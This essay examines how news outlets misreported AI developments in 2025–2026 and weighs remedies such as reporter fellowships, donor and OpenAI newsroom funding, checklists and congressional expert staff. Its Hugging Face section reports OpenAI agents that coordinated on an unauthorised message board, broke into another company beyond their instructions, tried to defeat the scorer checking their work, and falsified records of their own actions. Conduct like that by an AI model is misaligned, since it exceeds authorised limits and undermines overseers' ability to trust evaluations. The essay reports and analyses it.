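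A better measurement had been available since the day of the launch. METR, which had tested GPT-5 before its release, estimated that the model had a 50 per cent chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours 17 minutes. The figure for OpenAI's o3, released four months earlier, was about an hour and a half, so GPT-5 was roughly on the trend of the previous few years. In July an unreleased OpenAI model had also reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and OpenAI had said that this model was not GPT-5. There was therefore public evidence that OpenAI had a stronger model than the one people were complaining about.

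The doubters also had some evidence. In a trial METR published that July, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish their work when they used AI tools. Newport expected gradual improvement and phrased the title as a question. Marcus argued mainly that making models larger would not produce general intelligence, which is a separate claim and much harder to test.

Progress did not stall, however. On METR's stricter measure, which requires an 80 per cent success rate, GPT-5 could manage only tasks of about 25 minutes. By May 2026 the figure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was 3 hours 6 minutes. METR had changed its set of tasks in between, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is too large for any reasonable adjustment to erase. In July OpenAI's models found unknown flaws in real software and used them to break into another company. In September Axios' *AI's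 extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described a year of "breathtaking leaps" in AI's autonomy and its ability to hack and to speed up AI research.

Lack of knowledge was part of the cause, since users' disappointment is weak evidence of what models can do and better evidence was easy to find. Haste and incentives also contributed. OpenAI had promised a great deal, and a story about a boastful company's embarrassment is easy to write and people enjoy reading it.

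There was little to correct afterwards, because an essay can wrongly suggest that progress may be ending without stating any one false fact that an editor could fix. An outlet that reports a simulation that never happened, by contrast, has to change its headline. People who collect press errors about AI will therefore find false alarms more easily than mistaken dismissals.

### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

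Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. According to OpenAI, the models were "hyperfocused" on solving a test of their hacking ability and broke in to get the answers.

The first reports varied in tone. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) had a plain headline, but it mentioned only one model, whereas OpenAI had blamed a combination. Fortune (2026) called the disclosure "something terrifying" and used the word "rogue". Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said OpenAI had announced that two of its models had "gone rogue", but the word "rogue" does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. This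 small slip complicates Navaroli's complaint in the Columbia Journalism Review that journalists borrow such language from AI companies, because here a journalist wrongly attributed it to the company.

The larger error concerned the agents' motive, and it started with OpenAI. On 26 August METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators had spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

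The agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers. But many had concluded that their tasks could not be done honestly, and they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for a way to get those answers accepted. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent got its answer, so the attack gained them nothing.

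The corrected story was in one way more worrying than the original, because the agents were trying to defeat the check on their work. A student who already has the exam answers and breaks into the examiners' office to find out how they catch cheats has gone much further than one who steals the answers.

It was also less worrying in that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary under the same title. Many worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions to fool the automatic scorer. A headline about AI covering its tracks would mislead most readers about whom the agents were trying to deceive.

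The day after METR's report, Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, gave METR's numbers correctly but repeated the old explanation that the 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers. They write for Transformer, which specialises in AI, so haste is a more likely cause than lack of knowledge. OpenAI's own account, published the same day as METR's, did little to prevent this mistake. The account still called looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, although it also explained that agents went on attacking Hugging Face days after finding the right answers. On 1 September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported "thousands" of agents on the message board, well above METR's 1,200.

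METR's account has limits too. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they described as "often-unreliable". They looked almost entirely at one week in July. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they had made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. They stood by their conclusions. Their finding about motive is the best available, but they wrote only that the attack "seemed" to have that purpose.

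### The critics who denied that anything had gone rogue

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collected dismissive replies from the social network Bluesky. One user called the break-in a marketing pitch. Another wrote that "the only intent comes from the prompt", and a third said the behaviour came from training on science fiction and stories about hackers.

The marketing explanation, at least in this crude form, fits the facts badly, because no company would choose to advertise security failures like these. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed several warning signs. By OpenAI's own account, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board in late May, and the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI wrote in its July announcement that its security team had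 discovered the activity internally, but the timeline it published in August put the crucial alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in.

The claim about the prompt is also hard to defend. OpenAI had told the agents to attack a practice target, and it later wrote that they had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed". Some agents noted that they were going beyond their instructions. One paused after writing that it had been asked to attack the practice target and should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

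The third reply may well be partly true, but as Platformer points out, it is irrelevant. Knowing that an attacker got the idea from a novel does not help a company whose servers are under attack.

Dubach makes a more careful objection in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, separating what the models did from what the system around them permitted and arguing that 17,600 recorded actions "do not make a rogue AI". That depends on what "rogue" means. Both OpenAI's and METR's reports describe rogue behaviour in the sense of acting outside the limits that developers set. Neither report supports the more frightening meaning, an AI with a hostile purpose of its own, because the agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them. Critics were right to reject that meaning, but some then wrote as if they had also ruled out the first, and an editor who believed them would have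 dropped an important story. The AP's advice against humanising language, which followed in September, did not resolve this confusion, since a reporter can follow it and still describe everything the agents did.

### The extinction headlines, September 2026

The September coverage began with two short statements. On 8 September Jacob Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon was describing other people's beliefs and gave no probability. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and added a personal estimate that the chance was ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger's estimate covered ten years, but the end of the decade was only about four years away.

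Headlines soon mixed up the two. *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) attributed Hubinger's ten-year timeframe to Coxon, who had worked on the first stage of training models, not on safety. *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026) quoted Coxon accurately in the article but not in the headline. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) made the opposite change, reporting that three researchers, including Hubinger, had warned of destruction "this decade".

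Two weeks later the mixture had produced a new number. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined what looks like Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date, and told readers that the odds of humans still existing by 2030 were almost 90 per cent. Suppose Hubinger had meant exactly 10 per cent, spread evenly over ten years. The end of 2030 was about 4.3 years away, so the chance of extinction by then would be

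1 − 0.9^(4.3 ÷ 10) ≈ 4.4%

which is less than half the figure in the headline. It would be lower still if most of the danger comes from more powerful systems that nobody has built yet. Hubinger does seem to think so, since The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports a later clarification that today's models pose little risk. The column was a joke about pensions, and a reader may forgive it some loose arithmetic. But jokes spread numbers too.

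Other details changed in the same way. Huamani's Associated Press story, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), correctly said that Coxon had spent three years at two companies. Fortune republished it under a headline about what Coxon "saw in 3 years of working at the lab", although Mills had reported the day before that Coxon spent only four months at Anthropic. Huamani also wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but other reports gave the number of views, and one person can account for several.

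Newport, who had wondered in 2025 whether AI would get much better, responded to Hubinger's post with *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The title presents an estimate of a danger as a threat. A threat is something a person means to carry out if they don't get their way, but Hubinger was describing an outcome that Anthropic is trying to prevent. There is still a serious argument behind the title, because people may reasonably object when a company builds something that its own staff think could kill them.

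Critics of the coverage also misreported Coxon. Bode complained that Coxon's main concern was that software had become sentient and was contemplating killing everyone. In the posts that news outlets quoted, Coxon warned of "superhuman systems" that will soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power. Those posts don't mention sentience, and a system would not need to be sentient to do these things.

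In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why this warning had spread when so many earlier ones had not. Axios pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton had already put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and that Dario Amodei had given a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. Axios also thought the public was hearing such figures differently from researchers. Researchers may use 10 per cent as shorthand for great uncertainty, but passengers would not board an aircraft if the manufacturer's head of safety gave them those odds of a crash. Their refusal would be reasonable even if the 10 per cent were only a rough guess.

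Most of the September errors came from haste and the pressure to fit two people's statements into one headline. But a quick report could still be accurate. On 9 September, Stanciuc gave Coxon's actual job, kept the two statements separate, and explained that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate and that many serious researchers would put it far lower.

### Causes of the errors

Reading the original document would have prevented most of these errors, and in several cases the relevant passage was only a sentence or two long. It would not have prevented the errors in the drone story or the first reports of the Hugging Face agents' motive, because the original documents already contained them. The causes in the table are inferred from what people published, and the editors involved might explain their decisions differently. Four chosen cases can show how errors arise but not how common they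 are, especially since these four are well known partly because something went wrong. The table divides the fourth story into its July and September parts.

| Story | What changed on the way to the headline | Likely main cause | Other causes | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's chatbots, 2017 | A change of settings became an emergency shutdown | Lack of knowledge | Incentive to alarm, loose wording in Facebook's blog post | A researcher's reply and sceptical reports within about a day |
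| Air Force drone, 2023 | A thought experiment became a test result | Mistaken source | Haste | The officer's retraction, a day after the story spread |
| GPT-5, 2025 | A poor launch became a halt in progress | Lack of knowledge | Haste, incentive to mock an overconfident company | The models of 2026 |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | An attempt to fool the scorer remained a theft of answers | Mistaken source | Haste | METR's report after five weeks, though some outlets kept the old motive |
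| Extinction coverage, September 2026 | One person's probability acquired another person's date | Haste | Incentive to write a short, striking headline | Hubinger's clarification, in part |

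## Training, outside funding and in-house experts as remedies

People who want better coverage and laws have tried training, grants, checklists and expert staff. Most can say how many people they have trained or paid, but hardly anyone has measured whether the stories or laws improved. Training might have kept reporters from writing that Facebook shut its chatbots down in alarm, but it would have helped much less when an Air Force officer misspoke or an editor tried to fit two people's statements into one headline.

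### Fellowships and grants for reporters

Tarbell, the nonprofit that supports AI reporting, runs a one-year fellowship. According to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, fellows study AI and journalism full-time for about three months, with graded assignments, then work as reporters in a newsroom for nine. Salaries start at $75,000 and reach $135,000 for the most experienced. Many reporters earn less than that, so a fellow may be paid more than colleagues in the same newsroom.

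The fellowship addresses both lack of knowledge and lack of money. Hashim told Filan that fellows meet specialists during the course partly so that they have people to call later, when they are writing about an unfamiliar subject. A separate residency gives experienced reporters time to learn. One resident, who was moving from cryptocurrency to AI, spent the time studying and finding sources.

Until recently, Tarbell's grants for individual stories ranged from $1,000 to $20,000 and totaled about $400,000 over four years (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). The new fund is 25 times as large and will mostly give newsrooms between $50,000 and $500,000 each. NPR's Power and Influence team gets $250,000, and *Machine Gods*, a show by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton made in partnership with NPR, gets $480,000.

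The evidence that such schemes work is mostly anecdotal. *The Case for Journalism on AI* credits Ian Hogarth's Financial Times essay with helping to create the political will for a British government taskforce on AI, but its author, a Tarbell employee, says this was heard only anecdotally. Hogarth was an investor, so the essay's success doesn't show that training reporters helps. In a review on Manifund's grant database entry, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure whether people trying to do this work need fellowships. Mowshowitz never had trouble finding AI news to write about, but would still have been happy to see Tarbell get more money.

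The Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network pays reporters to investigate how governments and companies use algorithms on people, work that focuses more on present harms than on whether a model deceives its testers. In 2024 the center also announced a series of courses, which Karen Hao helped design, meant to train 1,000 journalists in two years, though that target doesn't measure whether their reporting improves.

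Somebody could find out whether the articles do get better. Tarbell could take its last 100 applicants, all good enough for a fellowship, and choose 50 by lottery. A year later, people who didn't know which reporters had won would compare five stories by each with the documents behind them. If each story took three and a half hours to check, about what it took Sumner and colleagues with health news, the work would come to

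100 × 5 × 3.5 = 1,750 hours

At $50 an hour, 1,750 hours of work would cost $87,500, less than 1 per cent of the new fund. Some of the people not selected would leave journalism or never write about AI, which would complicate the comparison. But it would still be much better evidence than a list of good stories by former fellows, because Tarbell picks promising people who might have written good stories anyway.

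### The donors behind Tarbell

In late 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately to NBC. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that the company was upset about who had paid for the reporting, not about the reporting itself. The story's author was a fellow of Tarbell, which had received money from the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about AI risks and was included in the story. NBC added a disclosure.

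The institute gave Tarbell only $150,000 of the roughly $26 million in grants that Manifund's database lists since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million, or 89 per cent. This foundation, formerly called Open Philanthropy, manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and is concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. In *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*, published on Fox News' website, Briceno (2026) complained that TIME and The Verge were not telling readers about this connection.

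Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replies that one firewall separates donors from Tarbell's work and another separates Tarbell from the newsrooms. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. People at several host newsrooms told Tani that fellows answer to the newsroom's editors. Tani also found that some fellows' stories were positive about AI, and that some criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

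This is a fairly good answer to the charge that donors interfere with stories, and Tani reports no case in which one did. But a funder can also influence the news by choosing which reporters and subjects to pay for. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists priorities that include accountability reporting on the most advanced AI companies, lobbying and AI incidents, along with AI's potential and its effect on jobs. A newsroom with a funded reporter on those subjects and nobody covering the software that decides welfare claims will publish more about the funded subjects, even if every article is fair.

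The choice of reporters raises the same difficulty. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* quotes Tarbell as saying it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment." But people who disagree about AI's dangers also disagree about what it means to understand AI. The experts who told Fermiano and Goerg that a focus on existential risk was a misconception would presumably judge applicants differently than Tarbell does.

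Tani thinks editors may want to hesitate before taking in reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view. Semafor, where Tani works, had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing anything by them. A leading specialist in the ethics of nonprofit media declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

Newsrooms probably shouldn't refuse donor money, since many of them would likely have no AI reporter without it. Readers who know that a donor paid for the reporting can at least take that into account.

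### Newsroom money from OpenAI

AI companies pay for journalism too. Tofel (2026) reports in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* that OpenAI had given American newsrooms $25 million in cash by October 2026. That is nearly as much as Tarbell had received from all its donors. Most of what is known about this money suggests that it helps newsrooms use AI rather than report on it. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) describes a typical scheme, in which a newspaper gets $500,000 to hire an AI fellow for two years to work on projects that help the business survive. Work such as building a tool to find subscribers does not teach the fellow how to read a system card.

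In September OpenAI added $10 million to the Lenfest scheme on its own (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). Half of this was credit for OpenAI's products. Newsrooms can't pay reporters with this credit, and using it may turn them into regular customers. OpenAI has also paid for newsrooms directly. Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025) reports that Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, had complained the year before about "companies begging OpenAI and Google for money".

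Tofel, who used to run the business side of ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, would not refuse OpenAI's money but assumes the company sees it as marketing and perhaps as a way to soften regulation. Tofel expects the funding to stop one day, as Facebook's support for news did. The Pulitzer Center notes that critics called earlier funding of this kind "philanthrocapitalism", because technology companies often concentrated it where regulators pressed them hardest.

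In *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*, Werdmuller (2026) describes being a senior technology director at ProPublica when it took part in the Lenfest scheme, and never feeling any need to depart from ProPublica's very careful approach to AI. But ProPublica is large and famous for its independence. A small paper whose only engineer depends on the grant would find it harder to risk displeasing the donor.

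Tofel trusts editors to stay independent of funders, and has seen them do so many times, but thinks larger gifts bring more temptation. Tofel discloses that two of the organisations that pass on OpenAI's money are occasional clients of his consultancy. He also asks newsrooms to name the AI company behind a grant for AI tools, as well as the intermediary. The same rule would suit Tarbell's partners, because their readers learn little from the name "Tarbell" unless they know who funds it.

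### Checklists for reporters

A checklist costs so little that it needs no outside funding. In 2022 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan read more than 50 news articles about AI and listed 18 common pitfalls. Several involve comparing machines to people, such as attributing agency to software, which the AP later advised against as well. Others include treating a company's spokespeople as neutral, repeating phrases from its publicity, giving performance figures without caveats, and misreporting what a study found.

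The list might have stopped the Jerusalem Post from misreading the 96 per cent figure in the blackmail study, and led Fast Company's editors to question the claim that chatbots were inventing languages. But a checklist can't catch a mistake in the source, as with the drone story, which Vice reported much as the Royal Aeronautical Society had published it.

It also mainly lists mistakes that make AI sound too impressive, which was a reasonable priority in 2022. An editor could have checked the 2025 articles about stalled progress against it and found little to change. A list for today would also need entries for the opposite mistake, such as judging the whole field by one product or treating a correction as proof that there was never anything to worry about.

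Nobody appears to have tested whether newsrooms that use the list make fewer errors. The list would be easier to test than a fellowship, because an editor could give it to half of the reporters and compare their drafts with the others'.

### Experts who work for the legislature

Legislators can also hire advisers who have nothing to sell. Congress did this in 1972 when it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). According to Transformer, which is part of Tarbell, the office produced about 750 reports in 23 years. Committee chairs requested studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. Some responses were quick, while the most thorough studies cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each.

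Newt Gingrich's Republicans abolished the office in the 1990s as part of a drive for smaller government. It cost $22 million a year, about $45 million in today's money, which is slightly less than Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on lobbying in 2025. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million a year and would have to suit a Congress whose committees matter less than they did.

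Unlike a visiting expert, an office like this can keep its staff for years, and both parties have some control over it. But the office only studied what committees asked it to, so it couldn't take up a problem that no committee had noticed. A study that took 18 months would also now describe models that most people had stopped using.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 to take on some of the old office's work. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Kosar says Congress could pay for more experts at any time, at a cost that would be a tiny part of the federal budget. But voters often think Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for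 hiring more.

Germany kept its equivalent of the OTA, and that office published a study of generative AI for parliament six months after ChatGPT launched. This shows that such an office can work quickly. It would be hard to show that the study improved German law, because many of Germany's AI rules come from the European Union.

Britain has tried to narrow the pay gap with AI companies by exempting its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, from the usual civil service salary limits. Staff who can run an evaluation themselves don't have to take a developer's word for the result. But the institute works for the government rather than Parliament, so the MPs who agreed to ControlAI's briefings would still have had to rely on a campaign group.

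### Fellows in congressional offices

Congress has no expert office of its own, so it borrows experts from outside programs. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places experts in new technologies in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation instead runs a fellowship to train conservative staff who already work in politics. It also helps run a network for more senior people, with dinners and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI holds an annual boot camp for congressional staff.

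Fellowships get some help to Congress quickly, and its members don't have to vote for the money. A fellow who has trained a language model can explain informally how a model can come to deceive its testers without anyone having programmed it to. But the office may lose that knowledge when the fellowship ends, and the fellow may hope to work next for a company the office is trying to regulate.

Critics complain that many fellows have ties to the technology industry. Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government, but asks why Congress relies on the industry for experts it could hire itself.

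The Horizon fellows have attracted nearly the opposite complaint. Tani recalls a 2023 Politico report that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" the group behind the fellowship, and that the group had funded fellows working on AI for Senate Democrats. So the foundation that provides most of Tarbell's money has also helped supply Congress with AI staff. A senator could read an article by a Tarbell fellow, ask a Horizon fellow about it, and take their agreement as two independent opinions. The fellows may well have reached their views separately, but the senator has no easy way to tell.

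A public office would avoid dependence on one donor, and this seems to me the best argument for paying for it out of taxes.

Nobody has shown that any of these schemes leads to better laws. Fellows and bills are easy to count, but state legislators already have plenty of AI bills, and it isn't clear that more would help. If more offices wanted fellows than a scheme could supply, it could allocate them by lottery. Researchers could then compare the work of offices with and without fellows, for example by asking lawyers to look for loopholes in draft bills without knowing which offices had a fellow.

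### An experiment on state legislators

One experiment did assign legislators at random, though it tested emails rather than advisers. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023). Each office got one of six versions, and each version went to about 1,200 offices. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and some only described the think tank. Each kind had one version that stressed technological competition and one that stressed ethics.

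One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). The researchers counted how many offices clicked a link for more information, signed up for an online seminar for legislators that December, or attended it.

Expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28 per cent compared with the plain description, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories work as well as expert information. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about competition, regardless of the legislator's party.

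These are relative increases, so they can sound larger than they are. If 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the plain description (a number invented for this example), 128 would have responded to the expert information and 134 to the stories. More than 860 would have ignored each.

The experiment measured only attention. A legislator may click on a story about a wrongful arrest and learn nothing about how facial recognition fails, or read a fact sheet and still vote as the party leadership asks. The researchers also sent the emails a year before ChatGPT appeared, when far fewer people were writing to legislators about AI.

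Still, it is useful to know that legislators don't need a dramatic story to get interested, and that facts don't put them off. The result should also worry anyone who explains AI safety for a living, because although Williams's arrest really happened, the false story of the drone that killed its operator would probably have attracted plenty of clicks too.

Some American states have full-time legislators with many staff, while others have a legislature that meets for a month a year. Better-staffed legislatures responded more to the offer of free teaching, so such an offer tends to reach the people who already have the most help. But offices in states with less experience of AI legislation were also more likely to respond, so the offer reached some people who were new to the subject.

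### What researchers could do

Researchers can make their work easier to report without waiting for newsrooms or Congress to change. They could begin with the first page, which may be all that a reporter with a noon deadline has time to read. Anthropic's figure of 84 per cent would have been harder to misuse if its first appearance had read something like this:

> In a fictional scenario that we designed to leave the model only two options, it chose blackmail in 84 per cent of runs. We have not seen this in ordinary use.

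Researchers should state the limits of a result next to the result itself, in the same sentence if possible. Liu and colleagues put their caution two sentences after the result, and the Berkeley press office left it out. Researchers sometimes fear that caveats will reduce coverage, but Sumner and colleagues found no sign of that in health news. Researchers should also read the press release before it goes out.

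They could make themselves available before publication too. Scientific journals often send papers to reporters several days early, on condition that nobody reports on them until an agreed time. The Science Media Centre in London uses those days to collect comments from scientists not involved in the work. An AI developer could share a system card early in the same way, so that the professor who is teaching until 2 p.m. has already read it. Hashim told Filan that organisations that connect climate experts with journalists helped inspire Tarbell.

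Early access has drawbacks. A company that chooses who gets the document can reward friendly reporters and leave out others, so it should also send the document to critics. Some findings have to stay secret, such as the weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI found. A clear, early report also doesn't help if it is wrong, as OpenAI's first explanation of its agents' motive seems to have been.

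Explaining research also takes time, and universities mostly reward researchers for publishing the next paper. But researchers could test a summary in an afternoon by showing it to ten people outside the field before publication and asking each to write a headline for it. If half of them write that AI blackmails people, the summary needs rewriting.
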